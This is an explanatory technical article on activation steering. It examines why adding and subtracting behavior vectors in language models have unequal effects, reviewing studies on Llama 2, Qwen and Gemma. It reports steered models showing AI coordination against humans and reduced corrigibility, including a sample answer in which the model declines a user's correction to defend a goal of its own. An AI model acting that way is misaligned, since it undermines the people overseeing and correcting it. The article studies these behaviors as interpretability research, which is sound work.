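# Asymmetry between adding and subtracting behavior directions in language models

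## Behavior directions and three ways to edit them

Activation steering is a way to change a language model's behavior by editing its activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while processing text, without changing its trained weights. Researchers first find a vector associated with a behavior, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), then add a multiple of that vector to the activations as the model runs. A positive multiple should increase the behavior, and a negative multiple should reduce it.

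*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a user suggests eating nothing but dessert at every meal and asks the chat model Llama 2 for its opinion. When the researchers added a sycophancy vector, the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted the same vector, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat. The example doesn't show whether addition and subtraction had equally large effects, because it omits the unedited model's answer, which might well have rejected the diet too. In many experiments the effects are unequal. Addition strengthens a behavior more than an equal subtraction weakens it, or subtraction changes the text in some other way.

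### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding and the output of every layer so far. Attention layers bring in information from other positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time. Both compute their output from the stream and add it back in. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

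Because the stream is a running sum, an edit at one layer remains there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Cancelling may be quite common. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads read information from the stream and write its negative back.

### Difference in means

A behavior direction is usually a difference between two averages. Take texts that show the behavior and texts that don't, record the residual stream at one chosen layer for each, and average the two groups separately. If μ₊ is the mean with the behavior and μ₋ the mean without it, then

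d = μ₊ − μ₋,  u = d / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so that u has length one.

Most of the skill lies in choosing texts that differ in the behavior and little else. Panickssery and colleagues used pairs of prompts that contained the same multiple-choice question but ended in different answer letters, one matching the behavior and the other its opposite. They recorded the activation at the letter and averaged the difference over many pairs, so that the topic and wording of each question cancelled out. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the same method and randomized which letter stood for the behavior, since otherwise the vector might just encode the difference between "A" and "B".

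Other researchers choose a different "without" group. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) built some vectors by contrasting a concept with its opposite, and others by contrasting it with text the model wrote from an empty prompt. Both kinds of vector have the same name, although μ₋ differs between them.

There is a mathematical argument for this simple recipe. Suppose we want to shift one group's activations so that their mean matches another group's, while changing them as little as possible in the least-squares sense. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that the best affine edit (a linear map plus a constant) is to add the difference between the two means. More elaborate methods also tend to find directions close to this difference. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), Herbster,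 Zborowski and colleagues trained a classifier to separate honest from dishonest responses and compassionate from dismissive ones, and the direction it found was close to the mean difference at every layer. However, the proof only covers moving from one group's mean to the other's. Subtracting the direction from a model that seldom shows the behavior roughly amounts to starting at the mean without the behavior and moving a further ‖d‖ away from the mean with it, which the proof does not justify.

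A mean activation difference can also be computed even when the individual differences have little in common. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 250 individual differences with their mean for each of a few dozen behavior datasets. The individual differences pointed in much the same direction as the mean in the datasets where steering worked best, but were scattered in those where it worked worst, with some at right angles to the mean.

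### Addition, subtraction and ablation

If h is an activation before the edit, its projection on the behavior direction u is the number h·u, the signed length of the part of h that lies along u. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) use the projection to split any activation into a part along u and a remainder perpendicular to it. All the edits here change only the projection.

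- Addition: h′ = h + αu, with α above zero.
- Subtraction: h′ = h + αu, with α below zero.
- Directional ablation: h′ = h − (h·u)u.

α is the steering coefficient. Papers scale it differently, so their coefficients are hard to compare. Panickssery and colleagues multiply the raw difference d, so a coefficient of 2 means a shift of 2‖d‖ along u. Herbster and colleagues scale theirs so that a coefficient of 1 means a shift equal to the gap between the two groups' mean projections.

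Here is what the edits do to three tokens whose projections start at 5, 2 and −1:

| Projection before | Addition, α = 2 | Subtraction, α = −2 | Directional ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

Addition and subtraction shift every token's activation by the same amount, so the distances between tokens don't change. Ablation removes each token's own projection onto the direction, which leaves every token with a projection of zero.

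Which tokens to edit is a separate choice. Panickssery and colleagues shift every position after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues shift only the last one. In both cases, the shift does not depend on what the activation already contains. Marshall and colleagues consider this a limitation because the amount of behavior produced by a fixed coefficient then varies with the prompt. Asking the model for the behavior has a less uniform effect. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared activations with and without a steering instruction in the prompt, and found that the instruction shifted some tokens strongly and others hardly at all. They illustrate this with a small Llama model instructed to be sycophantic, and observed a similar pattern for other traits and models.

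Researchers often use ablation to test whether a model relies on a direction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablating a single sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. The usual implementation, set out in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026), takes the direction from one layer and removes it at every token position and layer. Later layers therefore cannot write the direction back, whereas they can still write to it after an addition at a single layer.

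### Measuring asymmetry

Let f(α) be the mean behavior score, over some fixed set of prompts, when the steering coefficient is α. The baseline f(0) is the score of the unedited model. The response is symmetric at α when addition raises the score by exactly as much as subtraction lowers it:

f(α) − f(0) = f(0) − f(−α).

A measure of the departure from symmetry is the midpoint of the two steered scores minus the baseline:

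A(α) = [f(α) + f(−α)] / 2 − f(0).

Suppose a model scores 20 out of 100 on sycophancy when unedited, 70 after addition and 10 after subtraction. The asymmetry is the midpoint of the two edited scores minus the unedited score, which is 40 − 20 = 20. This equals half the difference between the gain of 50 and the loss of 10. The asymmetry is zero when addition raises the score as much as subtraction lowers it, and negative when subtraction lowers it by more. If subtraction had instead raised the score to 30, the asymmetry would have been 30.

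The most common summary of a steering experiment cannot detect any of this. Tan and colleagues measured behavior at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line by least squares, and called its slope "steerability". When the coefficients come in matching positive and negative pairs, the slope is the sum of α·f(α) divided by the sum of α². The baseline has zero weight, and each pair affects the slope only through the difference f(α) − f(−α). With coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, the model above has a slope of (70 − 10)/2 = 30. A model with the same steered scores and a baseline of 40 also has a slope of 30, even though adding and subtracting the direction change its score by the same amount. The slope is a fair measure of how much behavior changes across the full range of coefficients, but a high slope is not evidence that subtraction works.

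Research on steering by prompt has more often measured the two directions separately. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) gives each direction its own index and reports that models tended to move more easily in the negative direction. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) defines an asymmetry on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and gives an invented example. A model favors the young over the old in 60% of choices. A prompt pushing toward the young raises this to 80%, and one pushing toward the old lowers it only to 55%. On log-odds the shifts are 0.98 and 0.20, and their difference of 0.78 is twice what the formula for A gives on the same scale. In this example the shifts are unequal in both percentages and log-odds, but an asymmetry on one scale does not always appear on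 the other.

### Why a linear model would be symmetric

Suppose that everything above the edited layer were linear and the score were linear too. The score of an activation would then be w·h + b, for some fixed vector w and constant b. After the edit it becomes

w·(h + αu) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·u).

The added term α(w·u) does not depend on h, so averaging over prompts gives a straight line, f(α) = f(0) + α(w·u), and A(α) = 0 for every α. With several edited tokens, the added terms sum.

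When f is linear, a badly chosen direction makes w·u small, but this weakens addition and subtraction equally. An unusual default activation changes only f(0). Either can therefore affect the asymmetry only through a nonlinearity, which must come from the score, the readout (the computation by which later layers turn an activation into output), or a loss of fluency.

A probability score can respond nonlinearly to α even when the logits respond linearly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyzed a simplified model in which the logits are exactly linear in α, and the probability of the steered concept still follows an S-shaped curve because softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Partly for this reason, Tan and colleagues measured the difference between two logits rather than a probability.

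Researchers have disagreed about how linear the readout is. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has a "deeply linear structure", since layers read from it and write to it through linear maps. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, objects that this structure doesn't help predict the effect of an added vector. The stream at a late layer is a sum of earlier outputs, but adding v at one layer changes what later layers compute, and their MLPs and normalization steps are nonlinear. The objection seems right for steering. Elhage and colleagues mostly studied toy transformers without MLPs, and they set normalization aside. Free-form answers make the response to v even less linear, because each word the steered model picks becomes input for the next.

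Loss of fluency is also a nonlinear response of the later layers, but it deserves separate treatment because it can change a behavior score without changing the behavior. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, kept their coefficients between −10 and 10 because the models produced gibberish beyond that range in either direction. Milder damage begins at much smaller coefficients. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for their simplified model that cross-entropy, the error in predicting ordinary text, grows in proportion to α² when α is near zero, and they found the same U-shape in the real models they tested. Growth in proportion to α² means that adding and subtracting the direction increase the error by the same amount. This response is entirely asymmetric, because symmetric effects would be equal and opposite.

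The effect of lost coherence on a behavior score depends on the scoring method. Hao and colleagues rated behavior and coherence separately, then multiplied the two ratings into a combined score. This can create an asymmetry even when the behavior ratings are symmetric. For example, if behavior is rated 40, 50 and 60 under subtraction, no edit and addition, and coherence falls from 1 to 0.8 under both edits, the combined scores are 32, 50 and 48, an asymmetry of −10. Herbster and colleagues report the trait and the coherence of the text as separate scores, each from 0 to 100, so readers can see which one changed.

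### Why ablation is not a subtraction of the right size

For a single token, ablation gives the same result as subtraction with α = −(h·u), but this coefficient varies from token to token. In the table above, no single α takes 5, 2 and −1 all to zero. The token at −1 has to move up, so ablation pushes some tokens in the direction of addition. It also erases the differences between tokens along u, which subtraction preserves for later layers to use.

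*THESIS-MoE* (2026), a method for reducing sycophancy, includes both edits. Its "unconditional" version subtracts a fixed amount from the output of selected model components. Its "conditional" version subtracts c(h·u)u, where h here is the component's output. At c = 1 this is ablation; a smaller c removes a fraction of the projection, and a larger one reverses its sign. Unlike the fixed subtraction, the conditional version does not push an activation further against the behavior when it already points that way.

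Ablation has no opposite. Replacing u with −u turns addition into subtraction, but the component that ablation removes, (h·u)u, stays the same because the two minus signs cancel. So there is no f(−α) to compare with an ablation score, and the measure A does not apply to ablation.

In the fully linear model, ablation changes the average score by the same amount as subtracting the average projection, which is 2 for the tokens in the table. Even in this model, the researcher cannot choose the size of the subtraction, because it depends on where the model's activations lie relative to zero. If the average projection is negative, ordinary ablation amounts on average to an addition. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical activations are often far from zero, so offset ablation replaces zero with a chosen reference value.

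## What happens at positive and negative coefficients

Adding and subtracting a behavior direction can differ in how far they move the behavior score, how much they damage the text or the model's abilities, and what the model writes. One of these differences doesn't imply another. For example, subtraction can reduce a model's exam accuracy even when it barely lowers the behavior score, and addition can badly damage the text while raising the score a lot.

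### Seven behaviors in Llama 2

Panickssery and colleagues reported early scores for positive and negative coefficients on Llama 2, a model from 2023. Current models are far more capable, but the scores are still useful because they cover seven behaviors and include the baseline. The behaviors are sycophancy, hallucination, refusal, AI coordination (siding with other AI systems over humans), corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), myopic reward (preferring a small reward now to a larger one later) and survival instinct.

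The researchers edited layer 13 and scored the models on multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The multiple-choice score is the average probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behavior, over 50 questions not used to build the vector. For the open-ended questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 50 written answers from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the change from the baseline at a coefficient of +1, then at −1, with the baseline in brackets. 13B and 7B are the versions of Llama 2 Chat with 13 and 7 billion parameters.

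| Behavior | 13B, multiple choice | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | +0.17, −0.02 (0.22) | +0.45, −0.15 (0.30) | +0.68, +0.32 (0.26) |
| Corrigibility | +0.26, −0.12 (0.57) | +0.27, −0.44 (0.64) | +1.88, −0.52 (2.82) |
| Hallucination | +0.24, −0.12 (0.54) | +0.09, −0.42 (0.81) | +0.56, −0.68 (3.28) |
| Myopic reward | +0.17, −0.05 (0.49) | −0.02, −0.35 (0.75) | +2.73, −1.45 (1.65) |
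| Survival instinct | +0.28, −0.07 (0.35) | +0.28, −0.07 (0.34) | +0.91, −0.47 (4.75) |
| Sycophancy | −0.03, −0.07 (0.63) | −0.07, −0.15 (0.69) | +0.68, −0.32 (0.58) |
| Refusal | +0.08, −0.22 (0.78) | +0.15, −0.32 (0.74) | 0.00, −0.02 (4.62) |

On the 13B model, subtraction had a smaller effect than addition for five of the seven behaviors. On average, addition raised the probability by 0.17 and subtraction lowered it by 0.10. On the 7B model, subtraction had the larger average effect, lowering the probability by 0.27, while addition raised it by 0.16. Subtraction was weaker there only for AI coordination and survival instinct.

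The open-ended scores also come from the 7B model, edited at the same layer with the same coefficients, and subtraction is again weaker for five of the seven behaviors. Corrigibility shows most clearly that the asymmetry depends on the question format and the scorer as well as on the vector and the model. Subtraction had the larger effect on the model's choice between two given answers, but addition had by far the larger effect on what it wrote freely.

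Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy on multiple-choice questions in both models, and subtracting the AI coordination vector slightly raised AI coordination in open-ended answers. Panickssery and colleagues describe the vectors as moving all seven behaviors in the intended directions, which isn't quite true of these scores. With 50 questions per behavior, though, changes of 0.02 or 0.03 in probability are probably noise. The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because a 10 on the open-ended scale means calm acceptance of being shut down, and adding the vector raised that score.

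Panickssery and colleagues also ran the 13B model with system prompts, instructions that precede the conversation, asking for either the behavior or its opposite. These prompts changed the baseline, while the vector, layer and coefficients stayed the same. Without a system prompt, the myopic reward vector raised the probability by 0.17 and lowered it by 0.05. A prompt to care only about immediate reward raised the baseline from 0.49 to 0.81, and the vector then raised the probability by 0.13 and lowered it by 0.33. The vector seems to have a larger effect in whichever direction the probability has more room to move.

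Corrigibility doesn't fit that explanation as well. A prompt telling the model to resist all control lowered the baseline only from 0.57 to 0.53, but the effect of addition shrank from 0.26 to 0.06 and the effect of subtraction grew from 0.12 to 0.21. If the effects depended only on how much room the baseline left for the score to move, they should have stayed about the same.

### Ten personality traits in Qwen

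Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, did the same with personality traits on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba. They built a vector for each end of the Big Five dimensions, which psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Each vector is the difference in means between answers written under prompts that encouraged the trait and those written under prompts that discouraged it. They added each vector at the single layer where steering worked best, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the trait from 0 to 100 on held-out questions.

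| Trait | Baseline | Change at +1 | Change at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 63.3 | +25.1 | −21.0 |
| Consistent | 51.1 | +18.1 | −23.9 |
| Careless | 2.8 | +81.0 | −2.8 at most |
| Dependable | 93.5 | +0.2 | −24.6 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | +39.6 | −22.2 |
| Solitary | 30.5 | +15.8 | −21.3 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | +4.9 | −2.9 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | +5.1 | −19.0 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | +32.6 | −6.4 |
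| Calm | 96.1 | +0.5 | −41.3 |

Subtracting a trait's vector has a weaker effect than adding it for five of the ten traits. Carelessness is one of them, because its score starts at 2.8 and can't fall below zero. The table lists the traits in opposing pairs, and in every pair, addition is stronger for one trait and subtraction is stronger for its opposite. For example, the nervous vector had much more effect when added and the calm vector when subtracted, and both of these edits push the model towards nervousness.

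This model moves more easily towards being inventive, careless, outgoing, self-interested or nervous than towards the opposite traits, whether the researchers add one vector or subtract the opposing one. The two results are not independent evidence, because Feng and colleagues found that opposing vectors point in strongly opposed directions, so subtracting one resembles adding the other. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask whether subtraction is weak in general, since the answer depends on which end of the scale each vector is named after.

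In three of the five trait pairs, the model is easier to steer away from the trait it already shows. Before editing, it scores above 90 on dependable, compassionate and calm, so those scores have almost no room to rise. Feng and colleagues give the same explanation for dependability. The other two pairs show the opposite pattern. The unedited model scores higher on inventive than on consistent, and higher on outgoing than on solitary, yet it is easier to steer further towards inventive and outgoing.

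Adding a vector doesn't always raise a low baseline score by much. Carelessness and self-interest both start below 8. Adding the careless vector raised the score to 83.8, but adding the self-interested vector raised it only to 12.6, and to 20.8 at a coefficient of 2. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training. That may be right, though carelessness seems about as unwelcome in an assistant as self-interest.

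The same paper reports a strongly linear relationship between coefficient and personality score, which looks like evidence for symmetry but is compatible with a large asymmetry. The researchers rewrote a standard 44-item personality questionnaire as scenarios and steered the model with coefficients from −1 to 2. For most traits, the correlation between coefficient and questionnaire score was above 0.9. In their separate trait ratings, nervousness scored 6.6, 13.0, 45.6 and 96.8 at coefficients of −1, 0, 1 and 2. The correlation is 0.95, yet adding the vector once moved the score about five times as far as subtracting it once. The tested range also included two steps of addition but only one of subtraction.

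Adding and subtracting a vector sometimes have effects of roughly equal size. The inventive vector produces a 25-point increase when added and a 21-point decrease when subtracted. One study of the side effects of steering also found roughly mirror-image results at coefficients of 1.5 and −1.5.

### Sycophancy and random vectors

None of these numbers separates the effect of a particular direction from the effect of disturbing the model at all. A control with random vectors can separate the two. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) included one in its sycophancy experiments on Google's Gemma 2 27B, edited at layer 22 of 46, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, edited at layer 32 of 64.

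Each test item states a user's opinion on a philosophical question and offers two answers, one of which agrees with the user. The score is the log-ratio of the agreeing answer's probability to the other answer's, so zero means no preference. At baseline, Gemma scores 1.01 and picks the agreeing answer 59.7% of the time, while Qwen scores 3.00 and picks it 84% of the time. The researchers scaled every vector to length one, so the coefficients are large. They tested positive and negative coefficients with magnitudes up to 5000 on Gemma and 500 on Qwen, whose activations are much smaller. They chose a coefficient for each vector using half of the questions and measured its effect on the other half.

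Subtracting a sycophancy vector built by the same method Panickssery and colleagues used lowered Gemma's score by 0.88 and Qwen's by 1.97, and cut their rates of agreement by 8.9 and 20.9 percentage points. Taken alone, these results suggest that subtraction works well.

Ten random vectors of the same length give a more cautious picture. These are the average changes in the score:

| Edit | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
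|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the sycophancy vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Subtracting a random vector | −0.22 | −1.10 |
| Adding a random vector | −0.15 | −0.76 |

On Qwen, subtracting a random vector had more than half the effect of subtracting the sycophancy vector. The random vectors' effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.83, so the sycophancy vector's effect was only about one standard deviation beyond their average. On Gemma the gap was about four standard deviations, so the direction clearly matters there.

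Random vectors lowered the score on average, whether they were added or subtracted. If an edit weakens the model's preference between two answers, a positive log ratio should shrink towards zero, and it has further to shrink when it starts at 3.00 than at 1.01. This would add to the drop from subtraction and offset some of the rise from addition, so the results on this benchmark probably overstate the effect of subtracting the sycophancy direction itself. Detecting this requires testing random vectors as well as comparing +α with −α. However, adding random vectors to Gemma raised its rate of agreement by 3.0 points, even though the average log ratio fell.

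A behavior can be suppressed without a negative coefficient. Kelkar and colleagues mainly studied vectors from an existing library of roles, each the difference between the model playing a role and the model behaving as usual. Adding the vectors for a skeptic, a devil's advocate and a judge lowered sycophancy on both models. On Gemma the reductions ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, nearly as large as the reduction from subtracting the sycophancy vector.

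Raising sycophancy proved much harder. On Gemma, adding the vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator changed the score by only 0.03 on average. Qwen was not a fair test, because it already agreed 84% of the time and had little room to agree more, and the pacifist vector broke the model at the chosen strength. The role vectors are also all nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector, and playing a pacifist may have little to do with agreeing about philosophy, so these results don't establish that the models resist becoming more sycophantic.

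The scientist and contrarian roles make the sign even harder to interpret. Adding their vectors reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen subtracting them reduced it. Part of this difference may come from Qwen's general sensitivity, since a random vector lowers its score on average whether it is added or subtracted.

### Damage to ability and coherence

For damage, too, the evidence points in both directions, and much depends on what the researchers measure.

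Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13B model on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They reduced each question to two options and averaged the probability the model gave the correct one, so guessing would score 0.50. The unedited model scored 0.63. For six of the seven behaviors, the model scored lower at a coefficient of −1 than at +1. The gap was widest for hallucination, where the model scored 0.64 after the direction was added and 0.57 after it was subtracted. The drop from 0.63 to 0.57 removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing, although the researchers judge the overall effect on MMLU to be insignificant.

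Refusal is the exception. Adding that vector took the score down to 0.59, and subtracting it left the score at 0.64.

These results can be split into a loss that both signs share and a difference between the signs. On average, the midpoint of the two edited scores is 1.4 percentage points below the baseline, and each score is another 2.4 points above or below that midpoint. Disturbing the model in any direction would be expected to cause the shared loss. The difference between the signs is larger and depends on the behavior. It is reversed for refusal, so the results do not support a general rule that subtraction harms ability.

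The result also depends on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score by 0.02, and adding it lowered the score by 0.03. Subtracting the same vector at the same layer made the model worse at the exam questions in MMLU, where it scored 0.58.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured how adding and subtracting vectors at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-2B-it changed its MMLU accuracy. Their vectors stand for concepts that a response can mention, rather than traits such as sycophancy. With some steering methods, weak addition slightly improved accuracy, but reversing the direction removed those gains or turned them into losses. They conclude that the injected concepts interact with the abilities MMLU tests, because a harmless nudge in any direction would have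 helped equally under both signs. That seems a fair reading. By the measure A, a gain under addition that merely disappears under subtraction is asymmetric, while a gain that becomes an equal loss is symmetric.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) is the best-known report of subtraction having a harmful side effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that made the models malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. Subtracting the matching vector while the fine-tuned models generated text effectively reversed these changes, but it could also lower MMLU accuracy. The researchers then added the vector during training, so that the training data would push the model less in that direction, and this largely preserved MMLU accuracy.

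The comparison varies both the vector's sign and when it is applied, so it is not evidence that adding a vector during text generation has fewer side effects than subtracting one. The experiment does show that subtraction works when the model exhibits a lot of the behavior, as with the prompted myopia in Llama 2.

Adding a direction tends to harm the quality of longer answers more than subtracting it does. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used the same Qwen and Llama models as Anthropic, without the extra fine-tuning, and tested six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist with little confidence). They edited layer 16 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen (layer 16 for hallucination). They tested each persona with prompts that asked for it and prompts that discouraged it, and GPT-4.1-mini rated trait and coherence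 separately from 0 to 100.

For all six personas in both models, coherence fell in both directions, but under addition it began falling at smaller coefficients and fell more steeply. The researchers propose that subtraction moves the model towards neutral answers like those it normally writes, while addition pushes it towards text unlike anything it would usually produce. This fits how they built the vectors, with a neutral prompt on one side and an extreme persona on the other. Subtraction began to reduce coherence only once it had moved the model well past neutral.

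MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its starting value for every persona except hallucination, even at coefficients where the text was already incoherent. So the MMLU losses under subtraction in Llama 2 don't contradict the coherence losses under addition here, since picking one letter on an exam requires far less of a model than writing several paragraphs.

The stable MMLU scores are harder to reconcile with Anthropic's result, since the models and the procedure for producing the vectors are the same. Fine-tuning or the strength of the subtraction may explain the difference.

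Perplexity, which measures how improbable the steered text is under the unedited model, shows a third pattern. On Qwen, it worsened by similar amounts under addition and subtraction, although coherence did not. This resembles the U-shaped error curve of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, though they measured error on ordinary text. On Llama, perplexity rose markedly under addition, roughly in line with the loss of coherence.

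Izawa and colleagues also found that much of the damage depends on where the model is edited. They identified three attention heads in a single layer that contribute most to the persona, and steered only those. With coherence held at 80 or more, this gave the best control over the trait in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama, including both positive and negative coefficients. At least part of the harm from a large coefficient therefore comes from steering the whole residual stream, and a different edit could change the asymmetry between adding and subtracting.

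### Differences in what the model writes

Adding and subtracting a vector may move a score by similar amounts without producing opposite texts. Panickssery and colleagues print pairs of answers from the 7B model at coefficients of 2 and −2. When the model is asked for its favorite planet, adding the refusal vector produces a statement that an AI has no preferences, followed by a fact about Earth. Subtracting the vector produces an answer in the voice of a space enthusiast who picks Earth. A refusal score would capture the change to a direct answer but not the added personality.

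Something similar happens with corrigibility when the model is asked to agree to a more formal tone. It agrees after addition, but after subtraction it declines and explains that its purpose is to help in a way that is "both fun and engaging". Being less corrigible apparently requires the model to supply a goal of its own to defend.

In the milder sycophancy example, a user who believes in healing crystals asks whether the model shares the belief. With the vector added, the model recounts what many people believe about crystals and raises no doubts. With it subtracted, the model says first that it has no beliefs or opinions, then that there is no scientific evidence. The disclaimer about beliefs has little to do with flattery and looks more like the start of a refusal. The researchers selected these single answers and didn't include the model's answers without the vector, so the examples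 can suggest such side effects but can't establish how common they are.

Kelkar and colleagues tested whether subtracting the sycophancy vector makes Qwen contradict everything, using eight true and eight false factual claims. The model answered all 16 correctly, both with the vector subtracted and unedited. A simple keyword scorer had marked only 9 of the edited model's answers correct, in one case because it misclassified plain agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. The corrected count came from an AI reviewer that was not blinded to which edit produced each answer and saw only the first 500 characters, so the check is rough.

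Wording can also change when the underlying choice doesn't. In one example from Gemma, the user poses as the philosopher John Locke and argues that all knowledge comes from experience. Unedited, the model calls it an honor to talk to him and takes his side. With the skeptic vector added, it says that it must respectfully disagree. But when it has to choose between two answers to the same question, it picks the same one with and without the vector. A judge reading the text would report a big drop in sycophancy, while a multiple-choice test would show no drop. This may partly explain why the two formats give such different results in Llama 2.

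Adding a behavior vector with a large coefficient produces repetitive, incoherent text. Izawa and colleagues asked Qwen how to recycle household items, in a prompt that requested humor, and added the humor vector at increasing coefficients. Without the vector, the answer contains jokes about plastic bottles and scores 87.9 for humor and 78.3 for coherence. At a coefficient of 1, humor rises slightly to 91.2 and coherence drops to 45.6. At 2.5, the answer is mostly the word "like" repeated. The judge gives it 0.3 for coherence but still 55.9 for humor.

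In any response curve, the trait score at a large coefficient may come from text too incoherent for anyone to call humorous or sycophantic. Incoherence can also bend the curve back down, as it does here, so that addition seems to lose strength when the model has stopped making sense. Incoherent answers from the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas often used a lot of capital letters and lost their line breaks, which was less common for the other three personas.

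Repetition can also occur without an exaggerated trait. When Kelkar and colleagues added the pacifist vector to Qwen at a coefficient of 500, the model responded to all 16 factual claims by repeating a phrase about truth instead of answering. One of the random vectors also produced repetitive non-answers at a coefficient of 2000.

### How often subtraction is weaker

Panickssery et al. and Feng et al. together provide 31 comparisons in which the baseline falls between the scores at +1 and −1. Subtraction has the weaker effect in 17 of them, just over half.

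In Llama 2, subtracting a behavior direction has a weaker effect than adding it for AI coordination and survival instinct in all three sets of scores, and for corrigibility and myopic reward in two of the three. Refusal doesn't show this asymmetry in any of them. Sycophancy, the usual example of a behavior that is easier to add than to remove, shows it only in open-ended answers.

The baseline sorts the comparisons much better than the type of behavior does:

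| Baseline, as a share of the full scale | Comparisons | Subtraction weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 13 | 11 |
| 40% to 70% | 11 | 6 |
| Above 70% | 7 | 0 |

Several comparisons use the same model or nearly opposite vectors, so the counts overstate the independent evidence. Still, the claim that subtraction is weaker holds fairly well for behaviors the model seldom shows, but fails completely for those it shows most of the time. The two exceptions in the lowest group are hallucination in open-ended answers and the solitary trait.

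Some of this pattern would appear even if a vector pushed equally hard in both directions, because a score near the bottom of its scale has little room to fall. In the middle group, where scores have room to move both ways, adding the vector has the larger effect about as often as subtracting it.

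## How baselines and scoring scales create asymmetry

Adding and subtracting a vector can shift the log-odds of a behavior equally but change its rate by very different amounts. Suppose a model shows some behavior in 4.7% of its answers, a log-odds of −3. Adding a vector raises the log-odds by 2, and subtracting it lowers them by 2. Addition brings the rate to 26.9%, a gain of 22.2 percentage points. Subtraction brings it to 0.7%, a loss of 4.1 points. Measured in percentage points, addition appears more than five times as strong.

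The asymmetry reverses for a behavior that starts at a log-odds of +3. These are the effects of a shift of 2 from five starting points:

| Baseline log-odds | Baseline rate | Change after addition | Change after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | +22.2 | −4.1 |
| −1 | 26.9% | +46.2 | −22.2 |
| 0 | 50.0% | +38.1 | −38.1 |
| +1 | 73.1% | +22.2 | −46.2 |
| +3 | 95.3% | +4.1 | −22.2 |

Raising or lowering the log-odds by 2 multiplies or divides the odds by about 7.4. When a behavior is rare, its rate nearly equals its odds. A behavior that starts at a rate of 4.7% can therefore rise by many percentage points but fall by at most 4.7.

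For a baseline rate p and a shift of s, the gain from addition divided by the loss from subtraction is

[(1 − p)eˢ + p] / [(1 − p) + peˢ].

This ratio is 1 when p is 50%, whatever the shift. As p approaches zero, the ratio approaches eˢ, so stronger steering increases the asymmetry. From a baseline of 4.7%, the ratio is 2.4 for a shift of 1, 5.4 for a shift of 2 and 14.7 for a shift of 4. The gap in percentage points is wider at 26.9% than at 4.7%, so a behavior can start well above zero and still look much easier to add than to remove.

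### Scores from a judge

A judge that rates answers from 0 to 100 can produce the same effect more crudely. Suppose each rating changes in proportion to the trait until it reaches either end of the scale, and steering is strong enough to change it by 30 points. An answer rated 50 moves up to 80 or down to 20, which is symmetric. An answer rated 5 moves up to 35 but down only to 0, and one rated 95 moves up only to 100 but down to 65.

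An average baseline score isn't enough to rule out a floor effect, because many individual answers may be closer to zero than the average is. Suppose three quarters of the answers score 10 and the rest score 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the average is 30. If steering shifts each answer by 30 points, or until it reaches the end of the scale, addition raises the average to 55, but subtraction lowers it only to 15 because most of the answers hit zero after losing 10 points. It would help if researchers also reported how many answers already score 0 or 100.

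Converting the ratings to log-odds doesn't help here, because a rating of 5 doesn't mean a 5% chance of anything. A rating of 0 also doesn't show whether subtraction did nothing or moved the model further from a trait it already lacked. This ambiguity affects the careless vector in Qwen2.5, which has a baseline of 2.8.

### Traits that start near the ceiling

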